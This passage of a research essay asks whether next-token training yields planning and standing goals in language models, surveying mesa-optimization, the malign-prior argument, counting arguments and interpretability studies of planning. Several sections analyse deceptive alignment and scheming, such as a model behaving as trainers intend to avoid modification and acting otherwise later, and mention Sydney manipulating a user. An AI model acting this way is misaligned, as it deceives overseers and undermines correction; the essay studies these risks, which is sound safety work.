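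Planning fits both rules. People usually write with a plan, if only for how to finish the sentence, and people who write to teach or persuade also plan for effects outside the text. Novels and histories follow characters who pursue plans over many pages. A network that can represent these plans will predict the next steps better. Steinhardt's example is Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. To write a function that returns a running total, Codex has to create a variable for the total early on, and it often names this variable "sum". Steinhardt thinks it plausible that Codex is planning ahead when it does this. But Codex would write the same line if it had only learned to start such functions with "sum", so the example doesn't show whether it is planning or imitating.

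Steinhardt expects next-token predictors to plan less than systems trained by reinforcement learning, but to acquire most of the same machinery. He adds that a model that can represent complex plans won't necessarily use that ability to pursue long-term goals, but he describes ways it could come to do so. Developers might fine-tune the model with reinforcement learning. They might train it on reasoning selected for reaching the right answer, so that the next token is part of a successful plan. Or a prompt might bring out a persona with plans of its own, such as Sydney, the early Bing chatbot, which tried to manipulate a user into believing that the year was 2022.

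Steinhardt's essay is good support for the claim that lower loss brings planning. Its case for long-term goals relies mostly on things that developers and users do in addition to lowering the loss on human text. Reinforcement learning and training on reasoning filtered by outcome both change what the training rewards or contains, and a scheming persona gets its agency from a prompt.

### An objective that nobody specified

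If a network does search, its programmers haven't chosen what it searches for, because training scores only the network's outputs, not the objective behind them. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behaviour in training. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, an agent with the second objective would competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

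*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls an objective that stands in for the real one a proxy, and gives a reason why training might produce proxies instead. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, but humans care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Caring about pain directly avoids that computation. By the same logic, a network might search for continuations that sound fluent or well informed, because that is easier to judge than whether a particular author would have written them.

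Varied training text selects against crude proxies of this kind. A network that searched for well-informed continuations would predict encyclopedias well but comment threads badly, which would raise its loss. Hubinger and colleagues accept that enough varied training should eventually force a network to represent the training objective fully. But they point out that training might either change what the network pursues or teach it what training rewards, as a fact about the world, while it still pursues something else.

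*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses the term *deceptive alignment* for a model that behaves as its trainers intend during training so that it can pursue a different objective afterwards. In the paper's example, a robot on a small grid is supposed to go to corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are five rounds, and the trainers correct the robot only after each of the first two. If it goes to B immediately, the trainers change its objective, and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice and then to B three times, it reaches B three times. A robot that understood this would therefore go to A until training ended. Its real objective would have almost no effect on its behaviour in training, so training would do little to change that objective.

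"Risks from Learned Optimization" lists three conditions for deceptive alignment. The network must have an objective that extends past the next parameter update, which gives it a reason to avoid modification. It must represent the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and roughly what that objective is. And it must predict that the threat of modification will end.

Falling loss plausibly helps a model learn about its own situation. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a stock forecaster that reads about AI technology to predict share prices and learns about its own situation in the process. A language model trains on far more text about machine learning than that. But they say it isn't clear what would encourage a model to develop an objective that spans parameter updates. They think this is most plausible where actions have permanent consequences from one training episode to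 the next, or where the task otherwise requires planning across episodes. Neither condition holds in pretraining on a fixed text.

They also assume that a network that searches will have a coherent objective, though they acknowledge that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. A language model could run many small searches that each take their objective from the context, like the chess model that plans for White on one line and for Black on the next.

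### Agents inside an ideal predictor

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more extreme version of the argument, in which agents inside an ideal predictor come to influence it. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) explains this version clearly. The Solomonoff prior is a mathematical method for predicting any sequence of symbols. It gives every possible computer program a weight proportional to 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program that is 10 bits shorter gets about 1,000 times the weight. The probability of a sequence is the total weight of the programs that print it. To predict the next symbol, one keeps the programs that have matched the sequence so far and combines their predictions in proportion to their weights.

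The recipe ignores how long a program takes to run, so a very short program can simulate an entire universe for billions of years, and intelligent beings might evolve in it. Xu estimates that it would take perhaps 16 bytes to specify Conway's Game of Life, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading off an output, though he allows a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. He guesses that describing an important decision in our world would take at least a million bytes of data. The beings could work out that somebody might be using their universe's output as a prediction. They could make that output match our data exactly until an important decision, and then distort it to get an outcome they want. This strategy doesn't make the program any longer, because the beings think of it themselves.

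Researchers still disagree about whether this argument works even for the ideal predictor. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that no computer program can compute the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program couldn't use it or exactly simulate anybody who did. Cole Wyeth was sceptical of the argument, but in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) he says he now thinks it has no obvious logical flaw. The ideal predictor doesn't account for the fact that it must itself be running on a computer somewhere in the world, and this could make it take strange hypotheses too seriously. But for the argument to work, the other universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly, have a lot of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

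Most of the argument doesn't carry over to trained networks. Training adjusts a fixed set of parameters in small steps and doesn't weigh all possible programs. A network also has too little computation per token to simulate a universe. *From SLT to AIT* does relate Bayesian learning on neural networks to a bounded, computable form of induction over programs, and derives a limit on the expected prediction error. But gradient descent isn't exact Bayesian learning, and even if it were, a limit on error wouldn't settle whether the argument carries over.

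Commenters under Wyeth's essay argued about this. One thought that such limits would keep a time-limited version of the ideal predictor well behaved. Another answered that the limits apply to the total error, so an agent inside the predictor could be accurate nearly all the time and save its errors for moments that matter. Suppose a network lowers the probability of one correct token from 1/2 to 1/1,000. This adds 6.2 nats to the loss on that token, but raises the average over a trillion tokens by only about 0.000000000006 nats, which is too little to detect. Low average loss therefore can't rule out rare, deliberate errors in either an ideal predictor or a real one, but this is no reason to expect a trained network to make them.

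### Which gradient would reward a longer view?

The pseudonymous alignment writer porby accepts much of the argument in *Instrumentality Makes Agents Agenty*, and even thinks that some form of mesa-optimization is practically necessary in a sufficiently capable predictor. But porby rejects the last step, that this optimization would aim at something beyond the prediction.

porby uses *instrumentality* for the degree to which a system takes intermediate steps, which it doesn't value for themselves, in order to reach a goal. Like janus, porby sees nothing in next-token training that rewards such steps in the outside world, and therefore asks what gradient training could follow toward a network that cares about later events, where the gradient is the direction in which changing the parameters lowers the loss.

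Two networks could both predict "Paris" after "The capital of France is". One retrieves the fact and outputs it. The other first reasons that it wants some future outcome, that poor predictions would lead training to modify it, and that it should therefore retrieve the fact and output it. The extra reasoning doesn't lower the second network's loss, and raises it if it uses capacity that could have improved other predictions. Other critics add that an algorithm for multiplication would help prediction much more directly, so training should find that long before it finds a scheme for gaining power.

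Training on prediction also gives little reward for carrying out a plan. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay returned to texts that consist of a hash followed by the sentence that produced it. To generate a consistent text of this kind, a network could in principle choose a sentence, compute its hash, and write the hash followed by the sentence. But in training, its chosen sentence would almost never match the real author's, so the loss would penalize it for committing to that choice. It does better by assigning each possible hash character a probability equal to its usual frequency. When such a network generates text, it writes a random hash and then an unrelated sentence.

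porby calls systems without preferences about the world *goal agnostic* and considers some pure predictors the most powerful known examples. Whether a predictor is goal agnostic depends on the details of its training. If a critic scored long passages written by the model, training would reward the model for choosing early tokens for their effect on later ones. If the model had to collect clues and trick gatekeepers before it could submit a prediction, it would certainly learn instrumental behaviour, and might keep it outside that task.

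Like Jermyn and janus, porby grants that training doesn't rule out self-fulfilling prophecies or deceptive models. porby adds that the network's internal steps already serve a later purpose within each prediction, so a much larger model, or one trained to predict long stretches at once, could develop a worrying amount of internal planning. porby guesses that this would take a model well beyond what ordinary uses require.

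Defenders of the argument reply that training for prediction itself favors reasoning about consequences. A network has limited capacity, which it must divide between computing what it needs now and storing information for later positions. Fixed rules for dividing it will fail on some unfamiliar texts, and a network that predicts the results of each option could do better. Training could therefore lead toward general consequentialist reasoning, which the network might then apply to other things in ways that nobody intended. But the consequences involved in this argument are all inside the network, so something else would have to extend the planning to the outside world.

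Another reply is that goals have no built-in time limit, so a network that learns to want accurate predictions might also want them in the future, unless training specifically teaches it not to. Defenders often cite evolution, since humans pursue many things that it never selected for. But evolution rewarded animals for acting with later outcomes in mind, because their actions affected whether they survived and reproduced. Pretraining gives a network no comparable reward. Hubinger and colleagues themselves describe evolution as only an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof.

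The defenders' best answer is that the loss doesn't penalize a standing goal that leaves predictions on the training text unchanged, so their case doesn't require a gradient that rewards one. Such a goal could arise as a by-product of mechanisms the network learned for predicting people, and could persist through training. This answer is consistent with everything porby says about incentives, but it weakens the original claim. Lower loss would explain only the ability to plan, and whether a goal came with it would depend on which of many equally accurate networks gradient descent happens to find.

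## The case that the loss leaves the question open

The third position starts from the fact that two networks can predict text equally well even if only one of them has a standing goal, so we can't tell from their loss which one has it. A loss value limits how far a network's predictions can stray, on average, from text like its training text. We can infer very little from it about how the network arrives at those predictions, or what it would do in situations that the text doesn't contain. People who take this position can accept much of what janus says about the incentives in pretraining, and much of the case for internal planning. They deny only that falling loss settles whether standing goals will appear.

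### What a low loss guarantees

The loss exceeds the entropy of text by the average KL divergence between the true next-token probabilities and the network's. Call this gap k. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns it into a limit on how different the two sets of probabilities can be. The measure of difference is the total variation distance, the largest disagreement between two distributions about the probability of any set of outcomes. It is 0 when they agree completely and 1 when they have no outcome in common. In each context,

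distance ≤ √(KL divergence / 2).

Because the square root is concave, the limit also holds for averages, so the average distance is at most √(k/2). In the earlier example, the network gave 50/30/20 to words whose true probabilities were 70/20/10. The distance is 0.2, and the divergence of 0.085 nats gives a limit of 0.206, so the limit can be close to the actual distance.

A gap of 0.02 nats would give an average distance of at most 0.1. For any yes-or-no question about the next token, such as whether it will be a number, the network's probability would then differ from the true one by at most 10 percentage points on average. Large errors would also be uncommon, because a distance of 0.5 or more requires a divergence of at least 0.5 nats, which at most 4% of contexts could have.

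A network that pushed some goal in most of its predictions could not have such a small gap. But models may be much further from the true probabilities than this. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.25 nats above the entropy of text, which gives a limit of 0.35.

### New contexts and long texts

The average weights each context by how often it occurs in the text. Suppose that a kind of situation is 100 times more common in use than in the text, and that the network's errors are concentrated there. The average gap in use could then be 2 nats instead of 0.02, and the limit on the distance would be 1, which any two distributions satisfy. Situations in which an AI agent holds the passwords to a company's servers are probably more than 100 times rarer in web text than in the use of such agents. Networks often do well in unfamiliar situations,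 but the explanation has to come from how they generalize, not from the inequality.

The guarantee also weakens as a network writes more text. Divergences add up along a text, so over T tokens the total is Tk, and the distance between the network's texts and human texts is at most √(Tk/2). For a gap of 0.02 nats, this limit reaches 0.5 after 25 tokens and 1 after 100, which is about a paragraph. Small departures can also build into passages that no person would have written, and training never checked the network's predictions on such passages. The resulting text may still be sensible, since even a shift from one good story to another counts as a difference. But an agent's task can run to many thousands of tokens, and low loss guarantees nothing about a run of that length as a whole.

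### The same loss with and without a goal

A plain predictor and a network with a standing goal would have the same training loss if they gave exactly the same probabilities on all the training text.

Now suppose the second network's goal makes it deviate on one token in a million, adding 5 nats of loss each time. Its average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. As with the rare errors discussed earlier, this increase is too small to detect.

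Training would still act on the deviation, because gradients come from individual tokens. If the deviation raised the loss on a token by 5 nats, the correct token's probability could fall from 50% to 0.3%. The push toward the correct token is proportional to one minus its probability, so it would almost double. In a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, like Chinchilla's, this would happen 1.4 million times. If the deviations share a cause, training has many chances to weaken it. Long training on text where a goal would show is therefore better evidence against that goal than a low average loss is.

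The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines deceptive alignment, which he calls scheming when the model's aim is to gain power. He uses *slack* for the degree to which training tolerates a model that performs worse than it could. He tentatively thinks pretraining has less slack than later reinforcement learning, which is a reason to doubt that a goal would survive pretraining if it made predictions worse. But having little slack doesn't help when two goals lead to the same behavior throughout the training data, as in the mazes where every door was red.

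### What the average hides

The same arithmetic applies to abilities. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on following a plan from earlier in the text, and that the loss on those tokens falls from 3 nats to 1. The model's typical probability for the right token rises from 5% to 37%, a large gain in ability, but the average loss falls by only 0.002 nats. A loss curve therefore can't show whether or when a model learned to follow plans.

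Neubig (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, makes this point about skills in general. The study tracked when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reached fixed levels of accuracy on simple tasks such as retrieval, changing word forms and arithmetic. The order was similar across models, with a correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs, and models usually learned combined tasks after their parts. This suggests that models tend to learn skills in a regular order that the loss doesn't reveal. However, two models could learn the same skills in the same order and still use them for different purposes.

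### Which solutions training finds

If many different networks fit the text equally well, the result depends on which of them training tends to produce. Researchers call this tendency the *inductive bias* of a training method. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) describes an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues that shows how much can depend on this bias. The team trained "poisoned" classifiers by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on a separate set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way was perfect on the training data and scored 98.5% on the new data. The poisoned networks usually had parameters close to those of the ordinary ones.

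So bad solutions exist, even nearby, but ordinary training avoids them. The dispute about goals is largely about whether training would avoid unwanted standing goals as reliably.

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, later took up this problem in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He says that researchers understand inductive biases poorly, so he considers two possibilities separately. With high path dependence, the final network depends heavily on what it happened to learn first. With low path dependence, training produces much the same kind of network whatever route it takes, and general biases, such as one toward simplicity, matter more.

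### Counting the possible goals

The counting argument, as Carlsmith presents it, compares the goals that would lead a model to do well in training. Almost any long-term goal, whether for paperclips, staples or happiness, could give a schemer a reason to do well in training and wait to pursue it, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal, such as the one its trainers reward. Most of the possible models that perform well are therefore schemers, and we should expect training to produce one unless we have some other reason not to.

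Carlsmith doesn't fully accept this argument. Most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, but factories still make cars. Suppose there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step could halve the candidates. Then 100 steps would be enough to cancel the advantage, and a large run may have more than a million. Training might also prefer one whole class of models to another, even if the preferred class is much smaller. Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the argument more persuasive. It says only that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless something rules it out.

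He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that is already coherently goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat better than humans. He assumes the model went through pretraining and then reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* reaches a much lower figure, but also assumes training on human feedback after pretraining. Neither estimates the effect of next-token prediction alone. Whether a base model has a standing goal at all is part of the question, and counting possible goals can't answer it. The count also leaves out networks that take their aims from the context and have no goal of their own.

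### Simple goals

Under the simplicity argument, training may favor a schemer because a schemer can have nearly any goal, including a very simple one. According to a distillation of *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, deceptively aligned models are simpler than genuinely aligned ones, but they are slower and use more computation.

Carlsmith estimates that a schemer gains only a tiny advantage from having a simpler goal. Any capable model already has to represent ideas such as honesty and reward to understand the world, so a goal only has to point to one of them. If a model had 2^50 concepts, 50 bits would be enough to pick out any one. At one parameter per bit, the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion. A schemer would also have to work out why it should do well in training and check whether the time had come to act, and Carlsmith guesses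 that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning outweighs the saving. He also finds it implausible that rewarding a model for collecting gold coins would make it want to maximize hydrogen just because hydrogen was the easiest concept to point to, as might happen if simplicity mattered so much.

For pretraining, the argument can even count against scheming. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger, in work with others, considers "minimize next-token prediction error" about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which makes Hubinger more optimistic about pretraining than about later stages. Carlsmith doesn't see why this goal should be much simpler than seeking reward. Both are comparing possible goals, so they again assume that the network has one.

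### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope reply that the counting argument would also prove that neural networks can't generalize. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that get all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training picked one of them at random, the network would fail on new problems, but it generalized. Wider networks can represent more of these bad functions, yet they usually generalize better.

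"Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom" traces the error in counting arguments for scheming to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility equal probability when we have no reason to prefer one. It also parodies the argument that training favors schemers because their goals are simpler. By the same reasoning, a network trained on addition would memorize its examples and output a constant everywhere else, since that sounds simpler than learning to add. The essay puts the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

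They also doubt that an internal objective would amount to a goal in the ordinary sense. They imagine a hospital system that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would turn up odd ones that the classifier rates as low-risk, such as cleaning the room forever and never operating, but it wouldn't make the system blackmail the hospital into cancelling surgery. This is a good reason not to infer a standing goal from search alone, but the example relies on a narrow classifier, and a network with a richer model of the world might search for something more dangerous.

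Hubinger and the researcher John Wentworth defended a corrected argument in the comments. One version counts parameter settings instead of functions. Suppose a network has ten parameters that can each be 0 or 1. A function that needs only three of them leaves seven free, so 128 settings produce it. Only 4 settings produce a function that needs eight. By this count, simple functions are more likely, so networks should generalize. Defenders say that unwanted goals are still more likely too, because a model able to scheme could do well in training with almost any goal.

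One critic of the corrected argument pointed to a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek the coin, although countless stranger rules would also have fitted those episodes. A defender answered that this agent was far too weak to scheme. The two sides therefore disagree less about how many rules fit the training data than about whether the model already has long-term goals and can plan for them. A falling loss can't establish that it has such goals.

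*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a middle view and explains it with Bertrand's paradox. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if we pick two random endpoints, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the chord is chosen. Similarly, the proportion of unwanted goals depends on whether we count goals, functions or parameter settings. The post's author grants in the comments that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how training works.

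### Does training minimize the loss?

Alex Turner objects to a different step, which people on both sides use. They describe two algorithms in words, judge that the second would have a lower loss, and conclude that training will find it. Turner thinks loss doesn't constrain training so tightly. Developers often stop training while the loss is still falling, to make better use of their computers. And a small network trained on a larger network's output probabilities can reach a substantially lower loss than it would through ordinary training, even if the ordinary training continued until it stopped improving. In such cases, ordinary training fails to find parameters with lower loss that do exist.

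Hubinger replied that one can hold performance fixed at the level we expect from powerful models, then ask which networks the inductive biases favour among those that reach it. He added that such a network doesn't have to think about training. Turner said we don't know that training makes this kind of trade-off. Each training step only changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest on some of the data.

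Turner's objection applies to pretraining as much as to later training. It weakens both the claim that networks will learn to search because search would lower the loss and porby's reply that training would remove useless reasoning about the future because it wastes capacity. Training would still push directly against wrong predictions, since that doesn't require it to find the best possible network.

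### Selection among smaller parts

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) starts from units smaller than goals, called *cognitive patterns*. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside a model that influences its actions, perhaps only in some contexts. For example, a robot might have a pattern that makes it grab trash whenever trash is near the centre of its view. Training strengthens a pattern when the actions it causes lead to it being reinforced. In this scheme, a motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. That result can be as modest as having a closing bracket after every opening one.

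In reinforcement learning, a model could earn the highest reward by seeking reward itself, by scheming for some later end, or by having a patchwork of narrow motivations that together produce the rewarded behaviour. Since all three can do equally well, the post then considers what it calls implicit priors, which include simplicity, speed and the habits a model brings from pretraining. These habits can last through reinforcement learning. Many current models probably finish it without learning some of the cheats it would have rewarded, because they never tried them.

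The post is mainly about reinforcement learning, but its reasoning can be applied to pretraining. There, a pattern gains influence only by improving predictions, and porby's point is that wanting some outcome in the world doesn't improve them. The post also notes that widely useful patterns gain more than narrow ones, because more of the training text strengthens them. Pretraining should therefore favour a reusable way of working out what any given writer wants over a fixed desire for one thing, though such a desire could still emerge as a by-product.

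A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment, depending on what motivated it. It also says the original model left out an important influence, namely what AIs might conclude by reflecting on their own motivations.

Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing models in terms of cognitive patterns more widely, because terms closer to how training works could lead to better science. For base models, researchers would ask which patterns gain influence, and in how many contexts, which is more tractable than asking whether a network "has a goal". A pattern that favoured the same outcome in every context would be a standing goal. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has begun to measure how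 training selects for traits, with a framework that breaks down why a trait becomes more common. Its measurements cover reinforcement learning, so they don't show which patterns gain influence in pretraining.

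## Whether prediction training builds planning into the network

Researchers have looked inside trained networks for planning, meaning computations that prepare for later text, first in small networks and recently in full-sized language models. Finding information about a later word in a network's activations is not enough to show planning, because that information may not affect what the network writes, or may be there only because it also helps with the current word. The most informative experiments therefore alter the activations or the training and observe how the output changes.

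### Fitting the context

The idea of a mesa-optimizer moved from theory to experiment when von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained small transformers to predict the next item in artificial sequences. In the simplest task, each item was a list of numbers, produced by applying a rule to the previous item and adding a little noise. The rule stayed the same within a sequence but was chosen at random for each new one, so the network couldn't memorize it and had to infer it from the items so far. The network was trained only on prediction, with squared error as the loss because the items were numbers rather than words.

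Gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks, can also find such a rule. Take the sequence 1, 2, 4 and suppose that each number is the previous one multiplied by an unknown w. The squared error on the two known steps is

½(2 − w)² + ½(4 − 2w)².

Starting from w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent moves w to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. The prediction for the next number rises from 0 to 4, then 6, then 7, approaching 8.

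Von Oswald and colleagues proved that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out one such step. When they trained such a layer on prediction, it learned almost exactly the weights in their proof. Standard transformers with seven attention layers made about the same errors as seven steps of a faster version of the algorithm. Probes also found quantities that the algorithm would compute along the way. This matters because different algorithms can make the same errors, so the match in errors alone would be weak evidence.

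The team calls this a toy model of the mesa-optimization that Hubinger and colleagues described. The internal objective that the network reduces is the error on items that have already appeared. The value of w is a guess about the sequence rather than an action. The computation starts over with each new sequence, and no part of it refers to an outcome in the world. The experiment fits porby's view that a capable predictor may well optimize internally, but only in order to predict.

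*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) later narrowed the result. It proves that training leads to one step of gradient descent on this kind of error when the data meet a certain condition, but that trained transformers do not generally perform plain gradient descent on it. Language is much less regular than these sequences, and von Oswald and colleagues say the phenomenon needs more study outside controlled settings.

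### Preparing for later tokens

janus conceded that pretraining rewards a network for computations that help with later predictions, even at some cost to the current one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much this happens. They distinguish two explanations for why earlier activations help later on. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something that is useless for the current token because it may help later. With *breadcrumbs*, whatever helps now happens to help later too. For example, a model may represent that a butler is nervous in order to predict the word "trembled", and the same information may help it predict his confession two pages later.

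In ordinary training, the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked this effect in what they call *myopic training*, so that each position learned only from its own next token. If a myopic model predicts as well as an ordinary one, the features it computes to predict the next token are enough for predicting later tokens too, as the breadcrumbs hypothesis holds.

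The first experiment used an artificial task that requires pre-caching. The network reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one, but occasionally it has to apply a sine function to each of the previous ten and add the results. A two-layer network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one at each position and store it. It learned to do this through ordinary training even when only 1% of positions required a sum, so that each stored value had about a 90% chance of never being needed. Its scaled loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for always answering zero.

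The difference between the ordinary and myopic models was much smaller on real text. This experiment used models with GPT-2's design (124 million parameters), trained from scratch on short passages. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic one 3.40. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all reached 5.33, so the myopic model got about 94% of the ordinary model's improvement from context. In a related test, preparing for later tokens seemed to raise the ordinary model's loss on current tokens by only about 0.02 nats.

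The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size across Pythia base models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This is some of the most direct evidence that prediction training makes larger models prepare more for later tokens. However, the experiments started from models that had already had ordinary pretraining, so the gap may partly reflect how hard it is for a larger model to unlearn what it relies on. Preparation is also less than planning, because a network can store useful information without representing a particular outcome or choosing its words to reach it.

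How far ahead a model's activations carry information about later tokens depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information the codes contained about later tokens. On sequences from an artificial grammar, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, the amount of information stayed comparatively high for tokens further ahead, even in models trained only on next-token prediction. This makes sense because the right first step on a path depends on where the path has to end.

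### Choosing a word before reaching it

A later word can also influence an earlier one. A researcher quoted in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* gives the example of answering "An astronomer" when asked what to call someone who studies the stars. To predict "An" instead of "A", a model must account for the next word starting with a vowel. Next-token training therefore rewards looking at least one word ahead.

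Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this idea in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write suitable words beforehand (backward planning). They gave Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in over 80% of the cases that called for it.

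The researchers examined the models with transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate part of a model's computation into *features*. Each feature ideally stands for one concept, and most are inactive at any given moment. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before it had written "an". Switching off features like these made a correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five when a model had failed to write "an" made the word much more likely, whereas multiplying random features didn't help. The boost also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so these had much of the mechanism but didn't use it reliably.

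Given text saying that there were five dogs and four had left, the smaller models could calculate that one remained but wrote "there are 1 dog", so a lack of knowledge did not cause their failure.

Since these were post-trained models, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the tests on the base versions. The base models were slightly better at choosing "an", but only the post-trained ones became reliable at choosing "is" when one animal remained. Pretraining therefore seems to be enough for the simplest kind of planning, although this comparison covered only the models' answers, not the features behind them.

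### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming couplets test planning over a longer distance, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with the end of the first. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied couplets in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained assistant. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a more elaborate kind of transcoder, the team found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line.

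When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" much more often and changed the words leading up to it, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". They also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method might have missed some, or the model might not always plan.

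Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, extended this work to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base versions. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new line. Without steering, Google's Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it toward the rhyme sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in the few that were worst at rhyming.

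To test whether the second line led up to its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a new last word. For every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. The first line was gone, so the wording of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. The effect was stronger in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones, but base models showed it too.

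Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets. By changing rhyme features at the end of the first line, they could switch the rhyme in Qwen-3's larger models about 40% of the time. The wording of the second line also changed, but the new wording made the new rhyme no more likely than the old wording did. The models seemed to write most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, other features directed the model's attention back to the first line to retrieve the sound. A feature for a specific word only occasionally became active a few tokens early, as when a model wrote "in the night".

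The two results may differ partly because the tests did. Hanna and Ameisen kept the new rhyme's features switched on while the model chose the last word, so the model could have ended either version of the line with that rhyme. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme from the context, which makes a small effect of the wording easier to detect.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examined where models keep this information and whether they use it, in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, more clearly in the largest models of each family. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a similar line with a different ending, such as "fear" instead of "fright". If a model was using the information at the line break, its second line should now rhyme with "fear".

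This worked in 63% of samples at the best layer of Gemma-3-27B, though the test used only five pairs of prompts and the 95% confidence interval runs from 48% to 78%. It almost never worked in the other models, which kept relying on activations at the rhyme word. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads, which copy information between positions, accounted for about 90% of the effect. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme at the line break in both the base and post-trained versions of that model, so this mechanism doesn't depend on post-training.

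Ma and Rui found no comparable sign of planning in ordinary prose. On random documents, their probes could not predict the token eight positions ahead any better than word frequencies could. Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not be using the information the probe detects. Hanna and Ameisen could often tell from a model's activations which animal it would introduce in the next sentence of a story. But when they swapped in activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model switched to that second animal less than 10% of the time.

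These results somewhat support the claim that falling loss selects for planning, since larger models predict better and also tend to plan more. But the studies compare models of different sizes, not successive stages of one training run, and larger models usually have more layers to plan with. Greater size also doesn't guarantee the mechanism that Ma and Rui found in a Gemma model, since Llama with 70 billion parameters lacked it despite being more than twice as large.

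Hanna and Ameisen suspect that planning is hard to learn, so models acquire it only after exhausting simpler ways of lowering the loss. Teacher forcing may further reduce the pressure to plan. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan in on-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model has to continue from its own mistakes.

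### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a useful controlled case because researchers can compute the best line of play and know what looking ahead would involve. But strong play alone doesn't show that a network looks ahead. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) concerns large transformers that play without searching through moves. According to *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), this work reached grandmaster strength by training a transformer to reproduce the judgments of an engine that does search. The engine had already looked ahead when it produced the training data, so the transformer might have learned to recognize good moves without looking ahead itself.

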